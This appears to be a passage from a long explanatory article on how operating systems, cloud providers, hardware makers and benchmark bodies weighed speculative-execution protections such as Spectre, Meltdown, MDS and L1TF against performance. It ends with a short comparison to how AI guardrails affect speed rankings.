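| Meltdown | On | On | Off |
| Speculative store bypass (Intel and AMD) | Off | Off | Off |
| MDS | On | On | Off |
| MMIO stale data (2022) | On from Windows 10 version 1809 | On | Off |
| Branch history injection | Off | Off | Off |

Microsoft's *Guidance to mitigate speculative execution side-channel vulnerabilities* (2018) says that some protections are off by default so that users and administrators can assess the performance impact and their exposure to risk before deciding whether to turn them on. In January 2018, Microsoft had also explained that it wanted protection on every desktop because PCs constantly run untrusted code from web pages with advertisements and downloaded apps. A server might run only its owner's software, and it stood to lose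 more speed.

The table fits that reasoning fairly well. The defaults for desktops and current servers differ most clearly on Spectre variant 2, whose fix Microsoft had blamed for the slowdowns. But the kind of machine does not explain every default. Microsoft turned protections against Meltdown and MDS on in Windows Server 2019 and left them off in Windows Server 2016, although both editions can do the same work on the same hardware. Desktop Windows is similarly divided on the 2022 flaw, with the protection left off in Windows 10 version 1607 and earlier. Microsoft does not explain this pattern. One likely reason is that a company expects to test a new edition when installing it, whereas an update that suddenly slows an existing server causes trouble. Linux developers gave much the same reason for not turning SMT off in an update.

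On desktop PCs with AMD or Arm processors, Microsoft turns on only part of the variant 2 protection by default. That part protects programs from each other but does not stop a program from attacking the kernel. Owners must turn on the kernel protection themselves, and Microsoft warns that it may affect performance.

Microsoft says three kinds of server are at increased risk: those that host virtual machines, those where many people log in remotely, and those that run outside code, such as containers or untrusted database extensions. To add the missing protections, their administrators need firmware from the computer's manufacturer as well as the Windows updates. They then have to edit the registry, the database where Windows keeps its settings, and restart the machine. If the server hosts virtual machines, they may have to shut them all down first.

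The registry setting is a single number in which each binary digit controls a protection. Setting one of the first two digits to 1 turns off the protection against Spectre variant 2 or Meltdown, but setting a later digit to 1, which gives the value 8, turns on the protection against speculative store bypass. Microsoft supplies the right values for common combinations and a script that checks the result, but an administrator still has to read a long page carefully to get protections that home users get automatically. Microsoft publishes no figures on how many administrators have done this. The effort required probably keeps some exposed servers on the default.

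Those administrators also had no reported attacks to prompt them. On its server page, last revised in April 2024, Microsoft still says it has received no information that anyone used these vulnerabilities against its customers. When an attack leaves little trace, a lack of reports is weak evidence that none occurred, but it makes it harder to persuade a manager to accept a known slowdown.

### A short-lived off switch for Downfall

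Microsoft has also offered ways to turn protections off, sometimes for reasons other than speed. In January 2018, Intel found that its new firmware could make computers restart unexpectedly and might cause data loss. Microsoft released a special update that disabled only the variant 2 protection. That summer, some older AMD machines showed very high processor use after an update, and Microsoft suggested that affected customers consider turning off the same protection until it had a fix. It released fixes for several versions of Windows in August and for others in November. Customers who had followed the suggestion then had to turn the protection back on themselves, and those who forgot remained exposed even though the processor problem had been fixed.

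The 2023 case, Downfall, involved an owner's judgement of the risk. Downfall, also called gather data sampling, lets an attacker infer data left in the registers a processor uses to calculate with many numbers at once. It affects several generations of Intel processors, but not newer ones such as Alder Lake. Intel fixed it with a firmware update, which Windows enabled by default.

Microsoft at first documented how to disable the protection against the Downfall attack. ElevenForum's *KB5029778 How to manage CVE-2022-40982 "Downfall" CPU vulnerability* preserves the original instructions, which were for owners who did not consider the attack part of their "threat model", the attacks they needed to defend against. On a desktop PC, they had to install a Windows update from August 22, 2023, or later and set the registry value FeatureSettingsOverride to 2000000 in hexadecimal. The method applied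 only to systems running directly on the hardware, with Microsoft's virtualisation software off. Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft Offers Instructions to Disable Downfall Mitigations on Windows* took the option to disable the protection as a sign that the slowdown was substantial, though Microsoft had given no figures.

Microsoft removed the instructions for the switch on September 1 because, according to the change log, the option was "no longer available". The current version of Microsoft's *KB5029778* (2023) describes the protection as on by default "with no option to disable it". Desktop users had the option for about ten days. Server administrators had even less time, since the original instructions called for a server update dated September 12, after Microsoft had withdrawn the option. Microsoft did not explain the withdrawal, so it is hard to tell whether it changed its mind about the risk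 or ran into a technical problem. Old articles still give a command that Microsoft no longer supports.

### Attack vector controls in Linux

By 2025, Linux had separate start-up options for a long list of flaws. An administrator who wanted to recover some speed safely had to know what each flaw allowed and whether it mattered on that machine. It was simpler to turn every protection off at once. David Kaplan, an engineer at AMD, proposed letting administrators choose protections by type of attack, and Linux 6.17 introduced this that year. One of the patches to *x86/bugs* (Kaplan, 2025) makes the L1TF protection follow the new settings and turns SMT off only if the administrator asks for full protection between threads.

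The Linux kernel document *Attack Vector Controls* sorts the attacks into five classes and encourages administrators to disable protections against the classes that do not matter on their machines "in order to recoup system performance".

| Class | Attack | Default | When an administrator might disable it |
|---|---|---|---|
| User-to-kernel | A program steals the kernel's data | On | No untrusted programs run |
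| User-to-user | A program steals another program's data | On | No untrusted programs run |
| Guest-to-host | A virtual machine steals the hypervisor's data | On if the kernel supports virtual machines | No untrusted virtual machines run |
| Guest-to-guest | A virtual machine steals another's data | On if the kernel supports virtual machines | No untrusted virtual machines run, or only one runs |
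| Cross-thread | A program or virtual machine attacks its neighbour on the same core | Partly on, with SMT left on | The system keeps untrusted work off shared cores |

The administrator now tells the kernel about the machine, such as whether strangers can run programs on it, and the kernel chooses the protections. The documentation maps 18 flaws or variants to the five classes. When researchers find another, developers will add it to the same list, and an administrator's earlier choice will usually cover it. The older options still work and override the new ones, so administrators can keep the settings that suit them.

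If the only user of a workstation disables the user-to-kernel class, Linux drops its Meltdown protection, page-table isolation, because no other class requires it. Linux keeps clearing buffers against MDS, because programs can also use that flaw to attack each other. The user would have to disable the other classes as well to avoid the delay from clearing buffers.

The classes partly depend on one another. A program that can read the kernel's data can also reach other programs' data, so the documentation warns that full protection between programs requires protecting the kernel too. Likewise, full protection between virtual machines requires protecting their host. Yet the documentation's first example command disables user-to-kernel protection and leaves the other classes on. That could be reasonable for someone who trusts every program on the machine, but that person has little need for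 user-to-user protection. The command does not keep programs fully isolated from each other, even though it leaves user-to-user protection on.

The default for cross-thread attacks follows the 2018 L1TF decision. Linux applies the protections that work with SMT on and lets the administrator decide whether to turn SMT off. A machine with the default settings therefore remains vulnerable to attacks that can only be stopped by turning SMT off.

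### Removing a layer from Intel's graphics software

In 2025, Canonical and Intel agreed to remove Spectre protections from Intel's Compute Runtime, which lets programs use the company's graphics processors for general calculations through the OpenCL and Level Zero programming interfaces. Tom's Hardware's *Disabling Intel Graphics Security Mitigations boosts compute performance* reports that removing the protections could make these calculations up to 20 percent faster. Intel already provided an option to build the software without them and used it for its own downloadable versions. Canonical planned to use the same option for Ubuntu's packages, in time for version 25.10.

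Slashdot's *Ubuntu To Disable Intel Graphics Security Mitigations To Boost GPU Performance* quotes Phoronix's explanation that the change affects only Intel's compute software and leaves the kernel's protections in place. The change was therefore narrower than some headlines suggested, and programs that do not use that software run no faster.

Canonical said the kernel already dealt with Spectre, so protections in the Compute Runtime no longer added enough security to justify the lost speed. People running modified kernels without the usual fixes would see a warning when they built the software. Canonical acknowledged that some unknown risk remained, but considered it small. In *Ubuntu Disables Spectre/Meltdown Protections* (2025), the security specialist Bruce Schneier agrees with the decision, arguing that these attacks are hard to get working, that extracting useful data with them is difficult,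 and that attackers have much easier methods.

Schneier's reasons are more general than Canonical's. If attackers have easier methods, many Spectre protections are harder to justify, including the kernel's own. This argument is convincing for a home PC, where a fraudulent email may be enough to steal a password, but less so for a cloud host, where a customer who wants another customer's data may have no easier method.

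Canonical's argument depends only on the kernel's protection being present, which an administrator can check in the kernel's status files. When Linux developers withdrew STIBP in November 2018, the kernel had no other way, for most programs, to stop one program from training the predictor used by another on the same core while SMT was on. The developers were relying on a judgement that hardly anyone would try. A company that leaves variant 2 protection off on a Windows server that runs a lot of outside code relies on a similar judgement, even if nobody there made it deliberately.

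A redundant layer of protection can also become the only one if somebody later removes the other. For example, the owner of an Ubuntu workstation might follow advice in the Linux documentation and turn off kernel protections that seem irrelevant. Canonical's reason for removing the protections from the graphics software would then no longer hold on that machine, and the owner might not know the two decisions were connected.

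## What cloud providers and owners of dedicated machines did

A company with thousands of servers has good reason to choose its own settings instead of keeping the defaults. A public cloud company has to stop its tenants, the customers whose programs share its physical servers, from reading each other's data, while the owner of a dedicated cluster mostly runs its own code.

### Protecting every cloud server

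Google had a head start because its researchers were among those who found the flaws. Treynor Sloss (2018) writes in *Protecting our Google Cloud customers from new vulnerabilities without impacting performance* that the company began protecting its servers against Meltdown and Spectre variant 1 in September 2017, four months before the public heard of them. Variant 2 was harder to fix, and for several months the only sure solution seemed to be turning off the vulnerable processor features. That slowed many applications considerably and made their speed unpredictable, because one application could affect another on the same core. Then Paul Turner, a Google engineer, came up with retpoline, which changes the compiled program and leaves the processor's features on. By December, Google had protected all its cloud services against every variant then known. Google's *More details about mitigations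 for the CPU Speculative Execution issue* (2018) describes retpoline's effect on performance as "negligible".

Treynor Sloss's main evidence is that no customer filed a support ticket about the updates. The lack of tickets makes large slowdowns unlikely but is weak evidence against small ones. A customer whose program ran 3 percent slower in October 2017 had never heard of Meltdown and had no reason to suspect a security update.

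Amazon and Microsoft reported much the same. In *Processor Speculative Execution Research Disclosure* (2018), Amazon's cloud division, AWS, said that no virtual machine on its rental service, EC2, could read the memory of another or of the hypervisor. AWS had seen no "meaningful performance impact" for "the overwhelming majority" of workloads. Microsoft (2018) had updated most of its cloud, Azure, by the day of the disclosure. That afternoon it stopped letting customers choose when to restart the remaining virtual machines and began restarting them itself. It expected most customers to notice nothing and a few to see slower networking, which they could fix with a free feature.

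None of these announcements included benchmark results, and the companies had an interest in reassuring customers. ITPro Today reported that some AWS customers noticed slowdowns, which is compatible with Amazon's wording. Daniel Ayers's account of cloud providers turning protections off is harder to reconcile with these statements, but he did not name the providers and may have meant some of the many smaller ones.

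The announcements included no way for customers to decline the protections on the host. An opt-out would have made little sense, because a customer who declined could have exposed other customers on the same machine too.

### What the companies left to customers

The cloud companies protected the boundary between virtual machines. Inside a virtual machine, the customer usually runs its own operating system and has to protect programs from each other. On the day of the disclosure, *Google Compute Engine and today's security disclosures* (Nash, 2018) told Google's customers to update their operating systems.

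Amazon divided the work the same way for later flaws. AWS's *L1 Terminal Fault Speculative Execution Issue* (2018) and *Intel Quarterly Security Release (QSR) 2019.1* (2019), which deals with MDS, report that the company had updated all its EC2 hosts and recommend that customers patch their own systems. For L1TF, Amazon also suggested separating programs with different privileges by putting them in different virtual machines rather than relying on containers.

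Google sorted its products by whose code they run. Its *Product Status* page on L1TF lists its home routers as "not at risk" because they run only trusted code from Google. Google's cloud customers could be vulnerable if they ran several tenants of their own inside one virtual machine. Google's guidance on MDS was stricter for some of these customers. According to its *Product Status* page on MDS, those running other people's containers on Google's own container operating system had to disable Hyper-Threading as well as update. Customers who ran no untrusted code needed to do nothing more.

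Microsoft's *Guidance for mitigating silicon based micro-architectural and speculative execution side-channel vulnerabilities* makes the same distinction for Azure. It recommends extra protections for customers who, for example, run scripts that their own users upload. On Linux, these customers have to turn Hyper-Threading off or move to a type of virtual machine without it.

Turning off SMT also costs the customer money. Clouds sell processing power in virtual CPUs (vCPUs), and one vCPU is normally one SMT thread. On Azure, the customer asks Microsoft's support staff to turn Hyper-Threading off and then restarts the virtual machine, which goes from eight vCPUs to four, for example. Google's customers can change the setting themselves, but according to Google Cloud's *Set the number of threads per core*, someone who cuts an eight-vCPU machine to four still pays for eight. The machine's output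 falls by less than half, though. If the work ran 24 percent slower, as in TechSpot's rendering test, each job would cost about 32 percent more. Google Cloud says turning SMT off can even help with some heavy calculations.

In response to MDS, Google turned Hyper-Threading off by default on Chromebook laptops, which Apple and the Linux developers had not done. On Google's cloud, two vCPUs still share a core by default. A Chromebook runs code from strangers' web pages all day, and its owner may hardly notice the missing threads, whereas Google can sell every thread on a cloud server. It could safely keep SMT on there only if it kept tenants apart in some other way.

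### Core scheduling

Core scheduling leaves both threads of a core enabled but lets them run tasks at the same time only if those tasks trust each other. Phoronix's *Core Scheduling Looks Like It Will Be Ready For Linux 5.14* reports that nearly all the large cloud companies worked on the Linux version, and that an important motive was how many vCPUs they could offer per server.

In Linux kernel documentation's *Core Scheduling*, the procedure is roughly as follows:

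1. The software managing the machine puts tasks that trust each other into a group, and the kernel gives the group a label called a cookie. Any program that a member starts gets the same cookie.
2. When a thread needs something to run, the kernel looks at the tasks waiting for every thread of that core and finds the one with the highest priority.
3. For the core's other thread, it picks the highest-priority task with the same cookie.
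4. If there is no such task, the other thread stays idle, even if tasks from other groups are waiting for it.
5. The kernel interrupts the other thread so that it switches immediately.

Suppose virtual machines A and B belong to different tenants, have two vCPUs each and share a core with two hardware threads. An ordinary scheduler may run one vCPU from A at the same time as one from B. Core scheduling runs both of A's vCPUs together, then both of B's, and the core loses very little throughput. If A has only one busy vCPU, the second thread idles during A's turns even though B has work waiting. With SMT off, the core would have no second thread at all.

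Core scheduling should therefore be at least as fast as turning SMT off, and it usually is, except on a lightly loaded machine, where there are few tasks to pair up and coordinating the threads still takes time. It is also opt-in. Linux treats all tasks as mutually trusted at boot, so an administrator who installs a kernel with core scheduling but never defines any groups gets no protection from it.

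Amazon avoids most of this by allocating whole cores. AWS's *The EC2 approach to preventing side-channels* describes how a virtual machine with 16 vCPUs has eight cores to itself for as long as it runs, and even the smallest gets a full core. Amazon's cheaper "burstable" machines may take turns on a core but never share it at the same moment, and the hypervisor clears the previous customer's data at each switch. Amazon therefore doesn't need to leave threads idle to keep customers apart. But when a customer with dedicated cores has nothing to run, nobody else can use them, and the customer still pays for them. Customers who want more separation can have a physical server to themselves.

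Hyper-V, Microsoft's hypervisor, has had a core scheduler since Windows Server 2016. Microsoft's *KB4457951* advises companies that run their own Hyper-V servers with this scheduler to leave Hyper-Threading on, unless they also use certain Windows security features that the scheduler does not protect. It advises companies on older versions of Windows Server to consider turning Hyper-Threading off.

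### When the hypervisor is the neighbour

Core scheduling leaves a gap when a virtual machine hands control to the hypervisor, which happens regularly, for example to service a device. While the hypervisor works on one thread, the tenant's code may still be running on the core's other thread, where it can try to read the data the hypervisor is using, some of which may belong to other tenants.

Forcing both threads to enter and leave the hypervisor together would close the gap, but Microsoft (2018) judged that this could slow machines significantly. Azure's solution, HyperClear, gives the hypervisor a separate set of memory addresses for each virtual processor. While the hypervisor works for one tenant, it has no access to other tenants' data, so it cannot bring that data into the cache. This also saves time, because HyperClear flushes the cache only when a core switches from one virtual core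 to another, while the ordinary flush against L1TF can run many thousands of times a second. Microsoft kept SMT on and reported a "relatively negligible performance impact", again without figures.

The design also made the next flaw easier to fix. When Intel disclosed MDS in 2019, HyperClear needed only fairly small changes, according to *5/14*, a post on Microsoft's virtualisation blog (brucesherwin, 2019). One change, wiping sensitive data from the hypervisor's memory whenever it returns control, made many Intel machines faster because it let Hyper-V handle some earlier flaws more efficiently.

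Amazon's newer hypervisor, Nitro, already kept customers' memory out of its own address space. Linux developers had prototypes that would have protected the kernel in other ways, but doubted that anyone could exploit the gap in practice and that the protection was worth the overhead.

*Rain* (Hertogh, Quakkelaar and colleagues, 2025) showed that a cloud customer could steal data from another virtual machine on the same server. According to the paper, a complete software fix for the L1TF vulnerability on older Intel chips has such a high performance overhead that cloud companies settled for cache flushing and core scheduling. The researchers rented virtual machines as ordinary customers and combined L1TF with a second weakness that was harmless by itself. On Google's cloud, they stole a web server's encryption key from another virtual machine, in an attack that took 15 hours on average. On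 Amazon's cloud, the same attack got some harmless data from the host and nothing from other virtual machines. The researchers had both companies' permission and attacked only their own virtual machines, on servers they shared with nobody.

Google agreed that its customers had been at risk, paid the researchers more than $150,000 and introduced address space isolation, the kind of separation Microsoft had described in 2018. Google's L1TF page from 2018 had described the cloud infrastructure as "protected". Neither Google's monitoring nor Amazon's had detected the attack, so a real attacker might also have gone unnoticed. The lower-overhead protections had seemed good enough for seven years, partly because nobody had reported a realistic attack on a public cloud.

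### The case for switching protections off on a dedicated machine

If every program on a machine belongs to the same owner, there may be no one else's data for them to steal. Amazon made this argument in January 2018 about RDS, its managed database service. Each RDS virtual machine runs one customer's database engine, and customers cannot run other code on it, so Amazon saw no risk to them from one program spying on another. Amazon had already protected the underlying hosts, so it was not arguing against all protection.

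NVIDIA, which makes most of the chips used for AI, offers that choice to owners of its DGX computers. Companies use these machines, which combine NVIDIA's graphics processors (GPUs) with ordinary processors, to train and run AI models. NVIDIA's *Managing and Customizing TuneD Profiles* describes a ready-made profile, or group of settings, called "nvidia-no-mitigations" that starts Linux with all its processor mitigations off. An administrator adds it to the machine's normal profile with one command and restarts.

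NVIDIA attaches four conditions to its use:

- The machine is physically isolated or on a trusted network.
- It runs no untrusted code or containers.
- It does not run work for multiple tenants.
- Maximum performance is critical, and the owner understands and accepts the risks.

Under the heading "Danger", NVIDIA limits the option to "trusted, isolated environments where you control all code execution". An AI team that downloads other people's containers and software libraries would find that standard hard to meet.

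The gain from switching off the protections may also be modest. NVIDIA estimates that they add 15 to 30 percent overhead for programs that make many system calls, but only 3 to 8 percent for GPU computing. It gives no benchmarks for either range and advises owners to measure their own work with the protections on and off. It tells them to consider keeping the protections if the overhead is below 5 percent, and says that above 10 percent, switching them off "may be worthwhile in trusted environments". NVIDIA's estimates for GPU computing, the main purpose of these machines, all fall below that 10 percent threshold. An owner of 1,000 machines might still be tempted by a 5 percent gain, which would equal the output of 50 more machines.

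For GPU training that needs maximum performance, NVIDIA recommends the normal profile, which leaves the mitigations on. But a sample custom profile on the same page, described as "optimized" for training large language models, turns them all off. An administrator who copies the sample could remove the protections without seeing the warning, which comes much further down. In its July guide for Red Hat Enterprise Linux 10, NVIDIA (2026) keeps the four conditions, the warning and the advice on measuring. The normal profile should become active automatically when the owner installs NVIDIA's software, so the owner still has to switch the mitigations off deliberately.

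### A supercomputing centre that kept them on

Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons for the US government, refused to run its supercomputers without the protections even for a test, although it had a fairly good case for switching them off. Each node, or separate computer within the system, runs one job at a time, so two users' programs never run side by side. *Nuclear Meltdown?*, by Fullop and Green, gives the laboratory's reasons. An attacker might use the flaws to gain higher privileges or to read what an earlier job had left in memory, and could combine them with other attacks. The laboratory assumes that it faces "infinitely sophisticated attackers". An owner checking NVIDIA's third condition could easily overlook the risk to data left by earlier jobs, which remains even when users take turns on a machine.

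Because of that refusal, Fullop and Green could not compare the same system with the patches on and off. They used routine measurements from before and after January 2018, when other things were changing too. In a simulation of an asteroid, write speed fell by nearly 40 percent. The program spent about 5 percent of its time reading and writing data, so they estimated the overall loss at about 2 percent. (If the 5 percent dates from before the patches, the loss is a little over 3 percent.) Well-organised writes to the main file system slowed by 5 to 7 percent, hardly more than the normal difference between two of the laboratory's storage systems. Compiling software was affected most, with a typical loss of 20 percent, because it handles many small files.

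They had also worried that tiny delays on thousands of nodes would add up as the nodes waited for each other, but saw no sign of it. Early estimates that machines would lose 10 to 50 percent of their speed had made them consider rewriting the simulation programs. They calculated that a year of rewriting would be worthwhile only if it recovered about 25 percent of a machine's speed over the next four years. The actual losses were far smaller, and few users complained. It was easier for Los Alamos to be strict because its main work slowed so little.

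### How many machines run unprotected

NVIDIA supplies a no-mitigations profile for DGX machines, which suggests some demand, but it does not report how many owners use it. In their statements, the cloud companies tell customers what to do inside their virtual machines but do not report how many did it. An administrator can read a Linux machine's status files in seconds, but an outsider cannot, so a reliable count would have to come from the owners or from software that reports back from their machines. Ayers's recollections and the experience at Los Alamos show that some operators kept the mitigations on and others turned them off, but not how many did each.

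## How benchmarks put pressure on protections

A buyer can find out how fast a server is much more easily than how well it is protected. The Standard Performance Evaluation Corporation (SPEC) is a non-profit that writes benchmarks and publishes the results companies submit. Its CPU benchmarks time sets of demanding programs and combine the times into a single score. According to SPEC (2026), the committee responsible for these benchmarks includes AMD, Arm, Intel and NVIDIA, so companies that compete on the scores also help run the benchmarks.

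In one result from SPEC (2026), a Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE) server with two AMD processors scores 5.58. A server only about 0.2 percent slower would score 5.57, so even that small a difference is visible. If HPE added a protection that cut every program's speed by 3 percent, the score would fall to 5.41. A rival selling the same machine without the protection would still score 5.58 and rank higher, and readers could not tell why from the scores alone. SPEC's glossary of report fields has entries for the cooling and the file system but none for security protections, which companies can describe only in the notes.

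The strength of this pressure depends on the programs in the benchmark. SPEC's CPU programs mostly calculate and seldom call the kernel, so protections that act when a program enters the kernel should barely change their scores. Tests of web servers and networking are more sensitive to these protections. In Phoronix's 2019 tests, the default protections slowed two Intel machines much more than an AMD one, which changed how the two companies' chips compared.

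### How Phoronix traced the Linux 4.20 slowdown

Phoronix had already seen a protection change a ranking in November 2018, when it found out why the development version of Linux 4.20 was so slow. Phoronix's *Bisected* describes the search. On two Intel Core i9 machines, a set of scientific programs took 30 percent longer than before, and some Java tests up to about 50 percent longer. Compiling, database work and 3D rendering also slowed. Automatic tests that the site ran on other computers every other day showed that the slowdown had begun early in the period when developers add new features.

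Developers had added more than 354,000 lines of code in that period, and Phoronix at first suspected a change in how Linux sets the processor's clock speed or shares out processor time. It searched for the cause by bisection, in which the tester builds the version halfway between a fast one and a slow one, measures it, and repeats the process on the half that contains the slowdown. Each round halves the number of changes left to check, so 10,000 changes take only about 14 rounds. The search led to the STIBP patch.

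AMD's Threadripper processor did not slow down under Linux 4.20, and it began to beat a Core i9 in some tests it had previously lost. Phoronix's *The Spectre/Meltdown Performance Impact On Linux 4.20* compared that version with its default protections on and with as many as possible switched off. In a test that solves games of solitaire, a server with two Intel Xeon processors fell from first place to last under Linux 4.20, behind AMD's EPYC processors, unless Phoronix turned off the protection against Spectre variant 2. Phoronix called this an extreme case and noted that STIBP, part of that protection, usually had a smaller effect.

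Another problem with the comparison was that the Intel server was running STIBP, which Linux had not turned on for the AMD systems that Phoronix tested. Some users believed that AMD's processors needed it too, and readers could not tell from the speeds alone whether the chips were safe without it.

The original patch had lacked such measurements. Once kernel developers had them, they soon limited STIBP to far fewer programs. Most programs lost a protection because of the benchmarks, but the narrower version was fast enough to keep. Without the benchmarks, users would have had an unexplained slowdown and perhaps a reason to turn off every protection at once.

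### Intel's ban on publishing benchmark results

Earlier in 2018, Intel had tried to restrict measurements of this kind. It was distributing new microcode, the firmware inside a processor, to deal with side-channel attacks, under a licence that did not allow users to "publish or provide any Software benchmark or comparison test results" or to let anyone else do so.

The open-source programmer Bruce Perens objected. A processor uses its microcode all the time, so the clause seemed to cover any speed test of the whole machine, even one that a company ran on its own software. In *Intel Publishes Microcode Security Patches, No Benchmarking Or Comparison Allowed!*, Perens guessed that the fixes might make processors 5 to 10 percent slower, which would matter a lot to companies with many servers. He also pointed out that many owners let no outsiders run programs on their machines and might reasonably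 decide not to install the fixes. They would need to know how large the slowdown was to make that decision well.

The licence delayed the protection as well as the measurements. PC Gamer's *Intel catches heat for CPU benchmarking clause, responds to complaints* cites a report in The Register that Debian, a volunteer-run version of Linux, withheld its microcode package because of the licence terms. Debian users who would have accepted some slowdown had to wait or get the microcode elsewhere.

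Intel soon gave way and removed the benchmarking ban. Slashdot's *Intel's Reworked Microcode Security Fix License No Longer Prohibits Benchmarking* quotes Imad Sousou, who ran Intel's open-source centre, announcing the simplified licence. Perens approved of the new terms and thought Debian could distribute the microcode under them.

If the clause had remained, customers might have had to rely on Intel's own figures. A year later, Intel's figure for the slowdown from the MDS fixes was far lower than Apple's, and a customer who saw only Intel's could have badly underestimated the slowdown.

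### SPEC's disclosure rule

SPEC lets companies publish results from unprotected machines as long as they disclose it. Under the rule in SPEC's *Security Mitigations and SPEC benchmarks*, a company has to state whether the tested system had mitigations for three flaws: Meltdown, Spectre variant 1 and Spectre variant 2. The rule applies to nine benchmarks, including CPU 2017 and tests of Java and file servers. For each flaw, the company gives one of three answers:

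- "Yes" means that the system had the mitigation while the test ran.
- "No" means that it did not. A company that installs a patch and then disables any part of it must also answer "No".
- "NA" means that the system does not have the flaw. SPEC may ask for evidence, such as a public statement from the chip maker.

A "No" does not by itself prevent publication, but the company should expect questions. SPEC accepts only configurations that the vendor supports and recommends for more than the benchmark, so a company cannot remove protections only for the test. In January 2018, SPEC (2018) published a result with three "No" answers and a note that the result was meant to show "past performance". SPEC does not add the statements to results published before the rule.

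SPEC released a successor, CPU 2026, in May 2026, but the disclosure rule does not list it. SPEC's run and reporting rules for CPU 2026 are more general. They require a company to disclose every setting that differs from the default and to run a SPEC program called sysinfo, which records the state of the machine. Companies still include the three statements. In one CPU 2026 result, HPE answered "NA" for Meltdown and "Yes" for both Spectre variants. In another (SPEC, 2026), the server maker IEIT Systems gave the same answers, in the same words, for a machine with Intel processors. SPEC therefore probably still expects the statements, whether or not the rule formally applies.

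The three questions are dated because they do not cover L1TF, MDS or Downfall, although SPEC reserved the right to add flaws to the list. The sysinfo record fills much of this gap because it copies the status that Linux reports for each known flaw. HPE's record lists 15 flaws, of which ten do not affect the machine and five have mitigations in place. The record also shows the options used to start Linux, so a command to turn off all mitigations would be visible.

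One of these records, published by SPEC (2026), lists STIBP as "always-on". It covers a May 2026 test in which the server maker Supermicro ran the older CPU 2017 benchmark on a machine with two AMD processors and SMT on. Supermicro had tuned the machine for speed in several ways, so STIBP probably slows these processors only slightly, at least for programs that mainly calculate.

The "Yes" answers are IEIT's own claims. The company added its statements to the results file after the test, which SPEC allows. SPEC has no independent auditor, so its rules assume that testers are honest. Competitors provide some scrutiny, because a rival that suspects a missing protection has a good reason to request the full file. If a company announces a CPU 2026 score, any SPEC member can make that request, and the company has to supply the file within ten working days.

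SPEC is more lenient about protections that arrive after a test. If a company publishes a score for a machine that is not yet on sale and then learns that a fix will lower the overall score by more than 1.75 percent, it must publish a new result. If the machine is already on sale, SPEC only encourages it to do so. A score from before a security fix can therefore stay in the rankings next to scores for newer machines tested with the fix.

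### NVIDIA's warning about speed settings

Companies can also gain speed or consistency by changing other security settings. HPE and Supermicro turned off address space layout randomisation (ASLR) to reduce variation between runs, and disclosed this as SPEC requires. ASLR puts a program's code and data at unpredictable addresses so that an attacker cannot easily find them. IEIT left ASLR on.

NVIDIA's *Platform Configuration*, part of a benchmarking guide for its Grace server processors, recommends turning off ASLR too. It also recommends that Linux stop filling newly allocated memory with zeros, which saves work but means a program may receive memory that still contains old data. An optional setting lets ordinary users measure activity across the system. None of these settings turns off a side-channel mitigation, but NVIDIA warns at the top of the list that they "may affect system security".

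This warning is for the person who runs the benchmark, and someone who later sees the score in an advertisement may never read it. SPEC, by contrast, publishes its disclosures with the result. But even a complete disclosure may not explain the danger. The ASLR entry in SPEC's published description of NVIDIA's settings for CPU 2026 explains that turning ASLR off makes running times more consistent, but it doesn't mention security. Only readers who already know what ASLR is for will see that the company gave up some protection.

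### Guardrails in AI speed rankings

AI companies compete in similar tables. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, sends requests to public AI services and reports their speed and price. Its results reflect any guardrail that a service applies to every request, because the tester gets the same service as a customer. They leave out guardrails that developers add to their own applications. Companies apply different guardrails by default, so two entries for the same model could include different amounts of checking.

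MLPerf Inference, a benchmark from the industry group MLCommons, is more like SPEC's CPU tests. Hardware companies run specified models on their own machines, and the scores measure the performance of the chips and the software that serves the model. A company that added a separate guardrail would make its machine do more work without improving its score. Someone using these scores to plan a data centre has to allow separately for the computing that guardrails need.

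SPEC's disclosure rule does not cover either ranking. Without a similar disclosure about guardrails, a reader cannot tell whether a service is slower because its model is slower or because it does more checking.

Suppose two companies offer the same model on the same hardware. Without a guardrail, each service takes 100 milliseconds to produce the first token (a word or part of one) and then 5 seconds to write the rest of the answer. The second company adds a check on the user's request that takes 25 milliseconds. It can run the check before the model starts or alongside it. The results below assume that the check has its own hardware.

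| Measure | No guardrail | Check runs first | Check runs alongside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to first token | 100 ms | 125 ms | 100 ms |
| Time to complete answer | 5.100 s | 5.125 s | 5.100 s |
| Writing speed after first token | Same | Same | Same |
| Computing for the check | None | Some | Some |

In a ranking by time to first token, the company that runs the check before answering looks 25 percent slower. If ten other services take between 101 and 124 milliseconds, it drops from joint first place to twelfth. To regain its place without removing the check, it would have to cut the model's own time to 75 milliseconds. In a ranking by time to complete the answer, the same check adds only about 0.5 percent, and in a ranking by writing speed the two services tie. How much the company loses by protecting its users therefore depends on which measure the ranking uses.

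Running the check alongside the model removes the delay from the table, but the company still has to pay for the computing. If the company raises its price to cover this, it falls in the price ranking. If the check ran before the model each time, it would add 1.25 seconds for an agent that makes 50 requests one after another, which a test of single requests would not show.

A rule like SPEC's would be harder to write for guardrails. Meltdown and Spectre have official identifiers and known fixes, so "Yes" has a fairly definite meaning. A company could answer "Yes" to a question about guardrails whether it used a short list of banned words or a classifier that catches most attacks. SPEC's sysinfo program can read a machine's state from the inside, but someone testing an AI service can only send requests and look at the answers. If the service refuses a dangerous request, the refusal may have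 come from the model's training, with no guardrail involved.

A ranking's publisher could still ask each company which checks were on during the test, whether customers get them by default, and whether they run before the model or alongside it. Where a service lets customers turn the guardrail off, the publisher could report response times with it on and off, as Phoronix did with processor mitigations. Readers would then see how much of the wait came from the guardrail.

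## Design changes that kept processor protections switched on

On a recent processor, the protections that Linux turns on by default slow most programs very little. Some caused little slowdown from the start. Engineers reduced the slowdown from others by rewriting them, building them into new chips or applying them to fewer programs. For a few protections, Microsoft and the Linux developers provided no setting to turn them off.

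### Retpoline

IBRS, the firmware control against Spectre variant 2, was slow because the kernel had to set it on every entry. Paul Turner's alternative, retpoline, stops sensitive code from relying on the branch predictor for indirect branches and leaves the predictor itself unchanged.

The method makes use of the way processors handle function calls. When a program calls a function, the processor saves the address it must return to in an area of memory called the stack. It also keeps a private copy in a small buffer, so that it can predict the return without waiting for memory. The two copies normally match. Turner, in *Retpoline*, describes how to make them differ on purpose:

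1. The program calls a short routine. Both copies of the return address now point to a loop that does nothing.
2. The routine overwrites the copy on the stack with the address the program really wants to reach.
3. The routine executes a return instruction. The processor predicts the destination from its private copy, so it speculatively runs the empty loop.
4. The processor reads the address on the stack, finds that its guess was wrong, discards the loop's work and jumps to the right place.

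The attacker's training has no effect, because the program itself supplied the prediction a moment earlier.

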